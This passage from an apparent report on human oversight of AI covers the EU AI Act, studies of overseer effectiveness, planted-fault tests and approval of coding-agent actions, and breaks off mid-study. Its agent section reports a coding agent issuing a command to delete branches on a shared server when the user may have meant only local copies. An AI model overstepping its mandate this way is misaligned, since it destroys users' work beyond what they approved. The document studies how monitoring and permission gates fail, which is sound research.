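Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Using 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a gap where none exists at 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 from each group.

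A reviewer who handles one honest claimant per working day, with equal numbers from the two groups, would need 400 working days, or nearly two years, to collect enough cases. An office of 20 such reviewers that pooled its records would have enough in a month.

A small sample can easily mislead a reviewer. With 20 honest claimants from each group, the reviewer should expect two false accusations in one group and four in the other. But about a quarter of the time, the group that the software treats worse will have no more false accusations than the other.

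A reviewer needs to see far fewer claimants to detect a large gap than a small one. By the same formula, a reviewer could detect a gap between rates of 10% and 50% with fewer than 20 claimants from each group, so an individual may well notice a bias that large. Detecting a gap between rates of 10% and 12% would take about 3,800 claimants from each group.

Time alone may not solve the problem. A reviewer who sees only the people the software flags as dishonest never sees the honest claimants it cleared, and so cannot work out what share of honest claimants it flags. The reviewer also needs to know who was honest, which may become clear only after an appeal, if at all.

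Crootof and colleagues suggest designing systems to take different kinds of feedback from different people. A doctor could report one mistake, the head of the practice could report a pattern across many patients, and the hospital's administrators could decide when doctors should use the software. The doctor's report is still valuable because it may prompt someone to look for the pattern.

### The employer's pace and incentives

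A reviewer's employer decides how many cases the reviewer handles and what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the machine. By doubling the daily quota, a manager can halve the cost of each review (r in the earlier test of whether review is worthwhile). The hit rate (h) will probably fall too, but the manager will see the saving in the next budget, while the missed faults may take years to appear.

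Pressure can also come from outside the workplace. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes one such tool, NarxCare, insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But as Crootof and colleagues point out, a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the score wrongly flags cancer patients and is biased against women. A doctor may know this and still refuse the drug to avoid the risk of punishment, leaving the patient to suffer if the refusal is wrong.

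Neither more medical knowledge nor a warning about automation bias would remove that pressure. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the EU's law, finds that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### Blame without control over the system

A reviewer can usually reject an output but not change the system that produced it. If a Michigan official had cleared one person whom MIDAS wrongly accused, the agency would still have taken money from others who never replied. The official could complain, but only the agency's leaders could change the policy.

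Reviewers have even less control over a system's purpose. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, not only to its errors. Green argues that perfect reviewers would not answer this objection, and would even make the system harder to argue against, because the police could point to its accuracy. A reviewer who checks matches has no authority to decide whether the police should use facial recognition.

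The reviewer may still take the blame for the system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigators. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

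The investigators deserve some blame for not checking an obviously bad match. But even an investigator who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and rejected no correct ones would accept about ten wrong matches for every four correct ones. The leaders who chose to use such a system could have prevented far more errors than any one investigator.

The Navy's response to the USS John McCain collision also fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. It charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the navigation system on its destroyers. Green thinks operators can still be to blame, depending on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

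### Why keep reviewers at all

An audit can show that an agency treats two groups alike, but it does not let a person with unusual circumstances explain them. People who face a prison sentence or the loss of their income may want to tell their side to someone who can respond, and individual review can give them that chance even if it catches few errors. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them, although the source of the data affected perceived legitimacy far more.

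This is a strong reason to keep a person who can listen, explain and change the outcome, but a much weaker reason to keep a clerk who can only say that the computer will not allow something. It also supports a right to contest decisions, though Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to use that right.

Reviewers also correct some errors, as they seem to have done in Michigan. Keeping the software but removing the reviewers would probably have made things worse, and Green does not recommend that. But 44% of Michigan's fraud accusations were still wrong after review, so the agency should not have been using the system to accuse people.

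A third argument for reviewers is that institutions fail too. The aviation regulator did not learn enough about MCAS before the crashes, and Arizona required almost nothing of Uber. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists other ways supervision can fail, including oversight bodies under the industry's influence and laws that fall behind the technology. A regulator's mistake can also affect every user of a system at once, while a reviewer's usually affects one case.

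These failures are a good reason to have both reviewers and regulators, especially if they rely on different information. Hearing a phone call may help a screener catch an error that a database audit would miss, and the audit may reveal patterns that no screener could see.

### Checking the reviewers

If reviewers may be unreliable, someone should check them too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, takes this idea from democratic theory. Democracies make officials justify their decisions and leave office after a fixed term because officials may be incompetent or self-serving, and these checks give the public a reason to trust them. Laux wants to apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI, who may lack the skill or have bad incentives.

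Checking a reviewer takes more than a small spot check, which cannot reliably distinguish a fairly good reviewer from one who approves everything unread. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer passed about 944, of which four were faulty. An inspector who rechecked a random 100 of those, and never made a mistake, would have about a 64% chance of finding no missed fault. If the reviewer had approved all 1,000 unread, that chance would still be about 35%.

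The organisation could find out sooner by slipping in outputs it knows to be faulty. Bainbridge opposed artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system. That is a smaller drawback for someone who reviews documents than for someone who may have to act on an alarm in seconds. However, the reviewer may still catch more faults during the test than in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

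Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring oversight overall as coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose an agency reviews half its decisions, its reviewers notice 60% of the faults in those decisions, and the agency corrects 80% of the faults they notice. It corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, of all faults. The agency could truthfully say that its reviewers catch most of the faults in the decisions they review, even though 76% of all faults go uncorrected.

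Manheim and Homewood also distinguish "control", meaning measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs, from "oversight", meaning policy decisions and reviews of what has already happened. Laws tend to treat the two as the same. In the paper's terms, requiring a person to approve each output is control. An auditor who finds 100 wrongful refusals in last year's records is doing oversight, and may get those people compensated, but did not prevent the refusals. Tests before release can prevent harm only if someone has the power to change or stop a system that fails them.

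They conclude that an organisation has to explain which risks a reviewer addresses and why the arrangement is enough. No form of supervision may be good enough for some systems, in which case adding a reviewer does not make them safe to use.

### Humanwashing

Organisations can benefit from claiming to have a human in the loop even if that person does very little. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Besides the incentive that Article 22 creates, they point to a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a person played a role.

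They object to the word "loop" as well. In Sheridan's remote manipulators, the machine's sensors sent information to a person, who sent instructions back to the machine. A loan decision does not usually return to the many places its data came from. Calling this a loop suggests that the person steers the system continuously, when they may see only one recommendation at the end.

According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but when people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Both descriptions could be accurate if staff often departed from the algorithm for good reasons, so the agency would need to show how often they did and whether those decisions were better.

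Wilson and colleagues say that a claim is probably humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. This is a useful warning sign, but the organisation may never have measured the person's effect. Wilson and colleagues do not estimate how common humanwashing is, but they plan to study real workplaces.

### Approval, audits, incident reports and liability

Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative to relying on reviewers. An agency would have to justify a system before using it. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

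| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then on the professionals who will use it. After introducing the system, the agency would keep monitoring the results, for instance by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group.

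In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments must publish a report on the technology they want, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

The proposal addresses problems that a reviewer cannot solve, because the council can reject a system's purpose and the agency's leaders have to defend their choice. But a majority may approve a system that harms a minority, and a short trial may overstate how many errors staff will catch once they are used to the system. The proposal therefore also needs a way to find problems after a system is in use.

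Audits can do this by comparing thousands of cases. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in a state law. An audit of a developer may not show how well staff at a hospital or welfare office review the AI's output, so those organisations need audits too.

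Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's failure. If the operators at Three Mile Island had known about the similar incident at Davis-Besse, they might have left the emergency pumps on. But Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have reasons to hide failures or avoid looking for them, and see this as a strong argument against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without admitting fault.

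Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, including by making design changes that a reviewer could not. The Florida verdict against Tesla, for example, put some of the cost of a crash on the company that designed Autopilot. But a lawsuit requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to the system. That is easier after a car crash than after a wrongful refusal of benefits, when the applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

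## The EU AI Act and the conditions for effective oversight, 2021 to 2026

The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024, combines human reviewers with institutional checks such as record-keeping, incident reports and government supervision. Its rule on reviewers, Article 14, goes further than a ban on "solely" automated decisions because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system "effectively" while it is in use.

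High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, as well as AI in products such as surgical robots, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The law splits the work of arranging oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells exam-scoring software is a provider, and a university that buys the software is a deployer.

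### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change any of the five paragraphs of Article 14, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provision puts particular weight on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. As written, then, the overseer's job is to deal with those remaining risks, not to make up for a bad system, which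 answers part of Green's worry that human review can excuse one.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having an examiner re-mark every failed paper.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table concern software that ranks job applicants.

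| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves | Know that it handles foreign degrees badly, and notice if those applicants suddenly drop down the list |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank is not itself evidence of a good applicant |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a place in the ranking or a chance of success |
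| (d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the software ranked last |
| (e) | Stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

The list covers noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but it does not mention time. An overseer with eight seconds per applicant could have all five abilities but too little time to use them.

Point (b) unusually writes a psychological finding into law, but awareness is a weak remedy. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. The provider also only has to enable awareness, so it has not necessarily broken the rule if an overseer reads the warning and then follows the system blindly.

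Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must record who they were.

Suppose each checker catches 60% of wrong matches and rejects 5% of correct ones, like the overseer in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs. If the two work independently and either can block a match, they catch 84% of the wrong ones (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and reject about 10% of the correct ones. The gain depends on the two checkers working "separately". Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a screen and an aid, did no better than people working alone.

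EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match can do some of its worst damage in these areas. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect still need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are using the system to initially identify a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely" on the match. The word "solely" had already caused considerable difficulty in data-protection law.

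### What the deployer has to do

A provider cannot choose who oversees its system in a hospital or bank. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

The Act otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no limit on how many cases an overseer handles in an hour or how long a shift lasts. Courts and regulators may decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but nobody has tested this yet.

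Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe it presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend addresses a weakness of Allegheny County's arrangement, in which screeners kept correcting individual scores while the faulty tool stayed in use. Before they first use a system, public bodies and some companies, including those that score people's credit, must describe their human oversight in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. An inspector can read that description, but it is not evidence that the oversight works.

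The 2026 amendment weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to help them develop that knowledge, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty to use trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

### No measure of effectiveness

Under Article 15 of the Act, providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring it. Article 14, which covers human oversight, has no equivalent rules for the performance of the person overseeing the system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool will therefore learn how accurate it is, but nobody has to measure how often the hospital's doctors notice its errors.

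Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to fill this gap. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. A checklist is cheap, but oversight can satisfy every item and still be ineffective. An experiment measures how effective the oversight is, but it takes expertise and money, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

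*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks. One is that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. Uber's test car in Tempe would have passed, since Rafaela Vasquez could always brake or steer. Another check is that operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. This comes much closer to testing whether oversight is effective, but an auditor cannot verify it by inspecting the controls.

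Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company can justify its choices afterwards. They also expect the uncertainty to discourage small businesses from using AI at all. Vague law can therefore favour companies with good lawyers over those without any.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and exams, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. As of early December 2026, providers and deployers do not yet have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26, so there are no enforcement cases to show how regulators will interpret them.

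Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a company worried about Article 14 a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system easier to oversee.

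The European Union justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standard on human oversight will have a large say in what "effective" means in practice.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers providers' quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including any on human oversight, were still in development.

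The Commission must also publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, mainly to help companies avoid duplicate paperwork. By 2 August 2027, it must decide where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for those products, as long as overall protection does not fall.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Langer and colleagues worry that its oversight requirements are too vague to enforce. The delay alone resolves neither problem, but it gives the standards bodies time to include a test of overseers if they choose to.

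### Why a switch may protect more than a gate

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a person on the loop, while the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests a person in the loop. They think the AI Act's approach may protect people better, although it lets the system act without prior human approval.

Baum and Laux base their argument on the difference between what the two rules test. Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision, and a clerk who approves 300 loan refusals a day without reading them took part. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether someone can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The clerk would not meet that definition, but a supervisor who handles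 few refusals would, if they knew how the software fails, watched for those failures and could reverse them.

The comparison is between good oversight from outside the process and bad participation within it, so it does not show that being on the loop is generally better. A well-prepared loan officer who reads every file might protect applicants more than either. Courts and regulators have also interpreted Article 22 more broadly than its wording, as the Uber drivers' case showed. A person on the loop has the harder task in one respect, because a lapse of attention lets the faulty output through.

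Article 14 does not fall entirely on one side either. Its two-person check for biometric matches is a gate, since no one may act on a match until both people confirm it. Paragraph 4(b) specifically mentions systems that advise a human decision-maker, such as a doctor, who is usually in the loop. Baum and Laux accept that the same person often has to run a process and oversee it, but warn that this weakens the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest having someone independent review the pattern of decisions, or designing the software to flag when the person's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

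Article 14 may do more to prevent errors than Article 22 of the GDPR, but unlike Article 22, it gives a refused applicant no right to demand human intervention or contest the result.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The Act requires human oversight to be effective but doesn't define "effective", so Sterz and colleagues proposed a definition. They start from the purpose of oversight in Article 14, which is to reduce risk. A person can reliably do that only if some available action would avert the harm, and the person knows about both the danger and the action, is able to take that action, and wants to. The last column of the table compares these conditions with the text of the Act.

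| Condition | How it can fail | Where the Act addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects | The stop button does not work, or the organisation ignores the overseer's objections | Override and stop functions; the overseer's authority |
| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A warning leaves only a few seconds to work out what is wrong | Understanding and interpreting the system; competence and training |
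| Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders | Partly, through awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | A racist overseer of university admissions rejects highly ranked applicants of colour | Not directly |

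The Act is strongest on the overseer's power and knowledge, which a provider can influence through design. The overseer's attention and motives depend much more on the job, which the deployer controls.

An employer can weaken even a well-meaning overseer's intention to correct an AI system. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring overseers to file a report after every override may lead them to check more carefully, but it may also lead them to stop overriding.

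*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses this problem through workshops on designing oversight jobs. It suggests that people who find the work meaningful and satisfying are more likely to want to do it well. This is plausible, but workshops do not measure whether people in jobs designed this way catch more errors.

Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore treat an overseer as effective when that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The same conditions provide a test for Elish's moral crumple zone. An organisation that denies an overseer the power or knowledge to prevent an accident should not blame the overseer for failing to prevent it.

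The test is clear for the pilots of Air France Flight 447, whose instruments misled them, but less clear for Vasquez. If 73 uneventful trips would make almost anyone's attention drift, she lacked self-control in this technical sense and is less responsible. If she could have watched the road but chose to watch a television show, she had self-control but lacked fitting intentions, and she remains responsible. Both descriptions are partly true of her, and the definition does not settle how to weigh them.

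People also seem to feel less responsible when they lack a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who had one. This result concerns how responsible people feel, which may differ from how well they oversee. Still, an employer who gives overseers only nominal options may be teaching them that the outcome is not their concern.

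The four conditions work well for diagnosing why oversight failed, because a failure of each one needs a different repair. More training, for example, will not fix a broken stop button. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be to count as enough. They also deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of oversight.

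### How much the person can change

Causal power can range from a single veto to shaping the whole process. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases using an idea from the mathematics of computation, the *oracle machine*. This is an imaginary computer that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the outside source is a person. A query counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and an answer that merely stops the machine does not count.

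| Arrangement | Real questions | Example: planning a car journey | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the machine | Take the suggested route or ignore it | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage to stop the machine |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Choose between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one | Unclear information, too little time, a biased judgment that nobody checks |
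| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Answer questions about the trip, after which the planner may suggest a train | Unclear roles, tiredness, many small exchanges that change little |

Mathematically, a fixed series of questions is nearly equivalent to one large question at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions could become one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, or just over a million. A computer could handle either form, but no person could use the list. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that a designer must consider human limits separately from the formal structure, and they list failures involving the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures.

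Most of these occurred together in the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, which involved an ordinary alarm system and no AI. The alarm detected the fire correctly, but French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. An employee on his third day received a message that did not say exactly where the fire was. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then tried to reach his manager. Someone called the fire brigade over 30 minutes after the first alarm. Requiring a person to make the call protected firefighters from false alarms but made the response to a real fire much slower.

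Chiodo and colleagues think that "effective" oversight under Article 14 must mean more than trivial monitoring, but object that the Act does not tell companies which arrangement to use. They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction, because a person who takes part at several stages has more chances to spot a problem and bring in human values.

This is in tension with Baum and Laux's worry that a person inside the process loses critical distance. Closer involvement gives the person more influence but makes their check less independent. Neither argument is based on experiments that directly compare the arrangements. An organisation with enough staff could have one person work closely with the system and another review the results from outside.

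Involvement also makes blame harder to assign. In a long exchange, each answer changes the system's next question, so even a complete log may not reveal whose contribution caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure was responsible. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. Courts could divide responsibility for AI failures similarly, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver, but someone would first have to estimate how much each party had added to the risk.

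### Three layers of oversight in a hospital

One overseer rarely has the power and knowledge to deal with every kind of fault. Researchers from several disciplines met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, to work out how to divide the task. In the resulting framework, Gaube and colleagues separate oversight into three layers and apply them to an AI tool for detecting acute bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of bleeding.

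In the *real-time* layer, someone monitors individual outputs and can change them before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might notice that the tool has missed a bleed and correct that patient's report.

In the *systemic* layer, people look for patterns across many scans. A clinical safety officer might find that the tool has become less accurate over several months. A hospital committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the developers can retrain it.

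In the *compliance* layer, people enforce laws and contracts. A compliance officer might learn from patients' reports that the tool no longer meets the hospital's obligations, and then order the retraining.

People working in different layers need to communicate, so that the safety officer hears about a mistake that the radiologist keeps correcting. The AI Act contains parts of all three layers. Article 14 is mainly about the real-time layer, while the deployer's duties to monitor, report and suspend belong to the other two.

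Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last:

- *Handover*: the person takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scans without it.
- *Error detection*: the person recognises a faulty output and overrides it. The tool appears to work normally but has missed a bleed.
- *Synergy*: the person corrects faulty outputs and accepts sound ones so well that the two together do better than either alone. If the radiologist alone is right on 90% of scans and the tool on 92%, the pair has to exceed 92%.

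A hospital that wants synergy needs more than evidence of a smooth handover. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that synergy is hard to achieve when the machine is better at the task than the person. Sterz and colleagues describe a design that has achieved it on some tasks. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set.

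The researchers turned their framework into a template for describing who monitors what and who can intervene, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. Filling in the template can thus reveal a gap before anyone is hurt. But these were planning exercises, and the researchers did not measure whether hospitals or employers that use the template prevent more harm.

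### Testing an overseer with planted faults

An organisation can measure error detection directly by giving overseers outputs that it already knows to be faulty. For the head-scan tool, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect old scans on which the tool missed a bleed that doctors later confirmed, and others that it read correctly.
2. Mix both kinds into the radiologist's ordinary work, in the usual format and at unpredictable times.
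3. Record which of the tool's readings the radiologist changes.
4. Remove every planted scan before anyone can act on it.
5. Calculate the hit rate from the faulty readings and the false override rate from the sound ones.

Suppose a radiologist catches 27 of 30 planted faults. The observed hit rate is 90%, but luck plays a large part in such a small sample. The usual quick calculation of a 95% confidence interval gives 90% plus or minus 11 points, which runs past 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

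(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, q is the observed hit rate (0.9), n is the number of planted faults (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.964 ± 0.125) ÷ 1.128, or roughly 74% to 97%. A radiologist at the bottom of that range would miss about seven times as many faults as one at the top.

If a regulator required strong evidence of a hit rate above 80%, this radiologist would fail despite scoring 90%. With 30 planted faults, the lower end of the interval exceeds 80% only for someone who catches at least 29. A larger test is fairer to good overseers, because catching 270 out of 300, also 90%, gives an interval of 86% to 93%.

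The sound readings in the test are just as important. Suppose the hospital also planted 570 sound readings and the radiologist wrongly changed 57, a false override rate of 10%. If 1% of the tool's ordinary readings are faulty, the review is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 11 times as much harm as a false override, before counting the radiologist's time.

### What a planted-fault test misses

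Planting faults makes them more common, and people find faults more easily when they are common. Suppose a radiologist checks 100 readings a day and one in 1,000 is faulty. About two real faults appear in 20 working days. Adding 30 planted faults over that period raises the fault rate from 0.1% to about 1.6%. To only double the natural rate, the 30 would have to be spread over 300 working days, by which time the provider may have updated the tool. The test could therefore greatly overstate the share of faults the radiologist catches in everyday work, as the results for mammogram specialists suggest.

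The hospital can also plant only the kinds of fault it knows about, so a radiologist may do well on the test and still miss a new kind. Even among known faults, an average can hide a serious weakness. If the test contained only three bleeds in one part of the brain, and those were the three misses in the example, the radiologist detected none of the bleeds there. The hospital should therefore report results for each type of fault, although the samples will then be even smaller.

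Planted faults also cannot test for discrimination that shows up only across many cases. Langer and colleagues add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the people designing a test may disagree about which outputs are faulty. Such problems belong to the systemic layer, where an auditor can compare whole groups.

Planting a fault in a moving car or a working insulin pump would be dangerous, so overseers of live systems need to be tested in a simulator. Drivers in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt and that someone is watching them, and both may change how they behave. An hour-long test will also miss the boredom that sets in after dozens of trips.

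A deployer that chooses the faults itself and wants a good score can plant obvious ones and test its best staff when the workload is light. An outside examiner could draw the cases at random from past failures and choose the day. The AI Act does not require anyone to run such a test, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat one, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

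They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. This would save money, but an organisation with complete paperwork and inattentive overseers would pass the checklist and never run the experiment. It would be better to judge whether testing is worth its cost by how much harm a missed fault could do.

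## Approving the actions of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Coding agents have turned ordinary programmers into overseers. An agent asked to fix a failing test may read files, edit code, install packages and run commands on the user's computer. Before an action that could do damage, the agent's software can pause and display a *permission prompt*, which shows the proposed command and lets the user approve or reject it. Nothing happens until the user answers, so the prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

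Asking the user makes sense because they know what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes by Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No one could tell from the command alone which the user meant.

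### Why agents strain the prompt

Prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Horvitz's rule for when software should ask the user does not account for the strain of answering so many questions.

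The user is also trying to finish a task while judging whether each step towards it is safe, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. In the flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s, complacency appeared when people had other work to do, as an agent's user always does. Wanting the task done also gives the user a reason to click "approve".

Reviewing an agent's finished code does not make up for careless approvals, because some actions leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent that reads a file of passwords can expose them without changing any code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

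Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. This again suggests that awareness, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on to counter automation bias, is a weak remedy.

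In a survey of 107 developers by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. This decline in care is usually called *approval fatigue*.

### What users approve and reject

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

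Users reject an agent's proposal much more often when it is a plan for the whole task, turning down 39% of such plans. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and users see it while they are still thinking about the task. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they would recognise a dangerous plan.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

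### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

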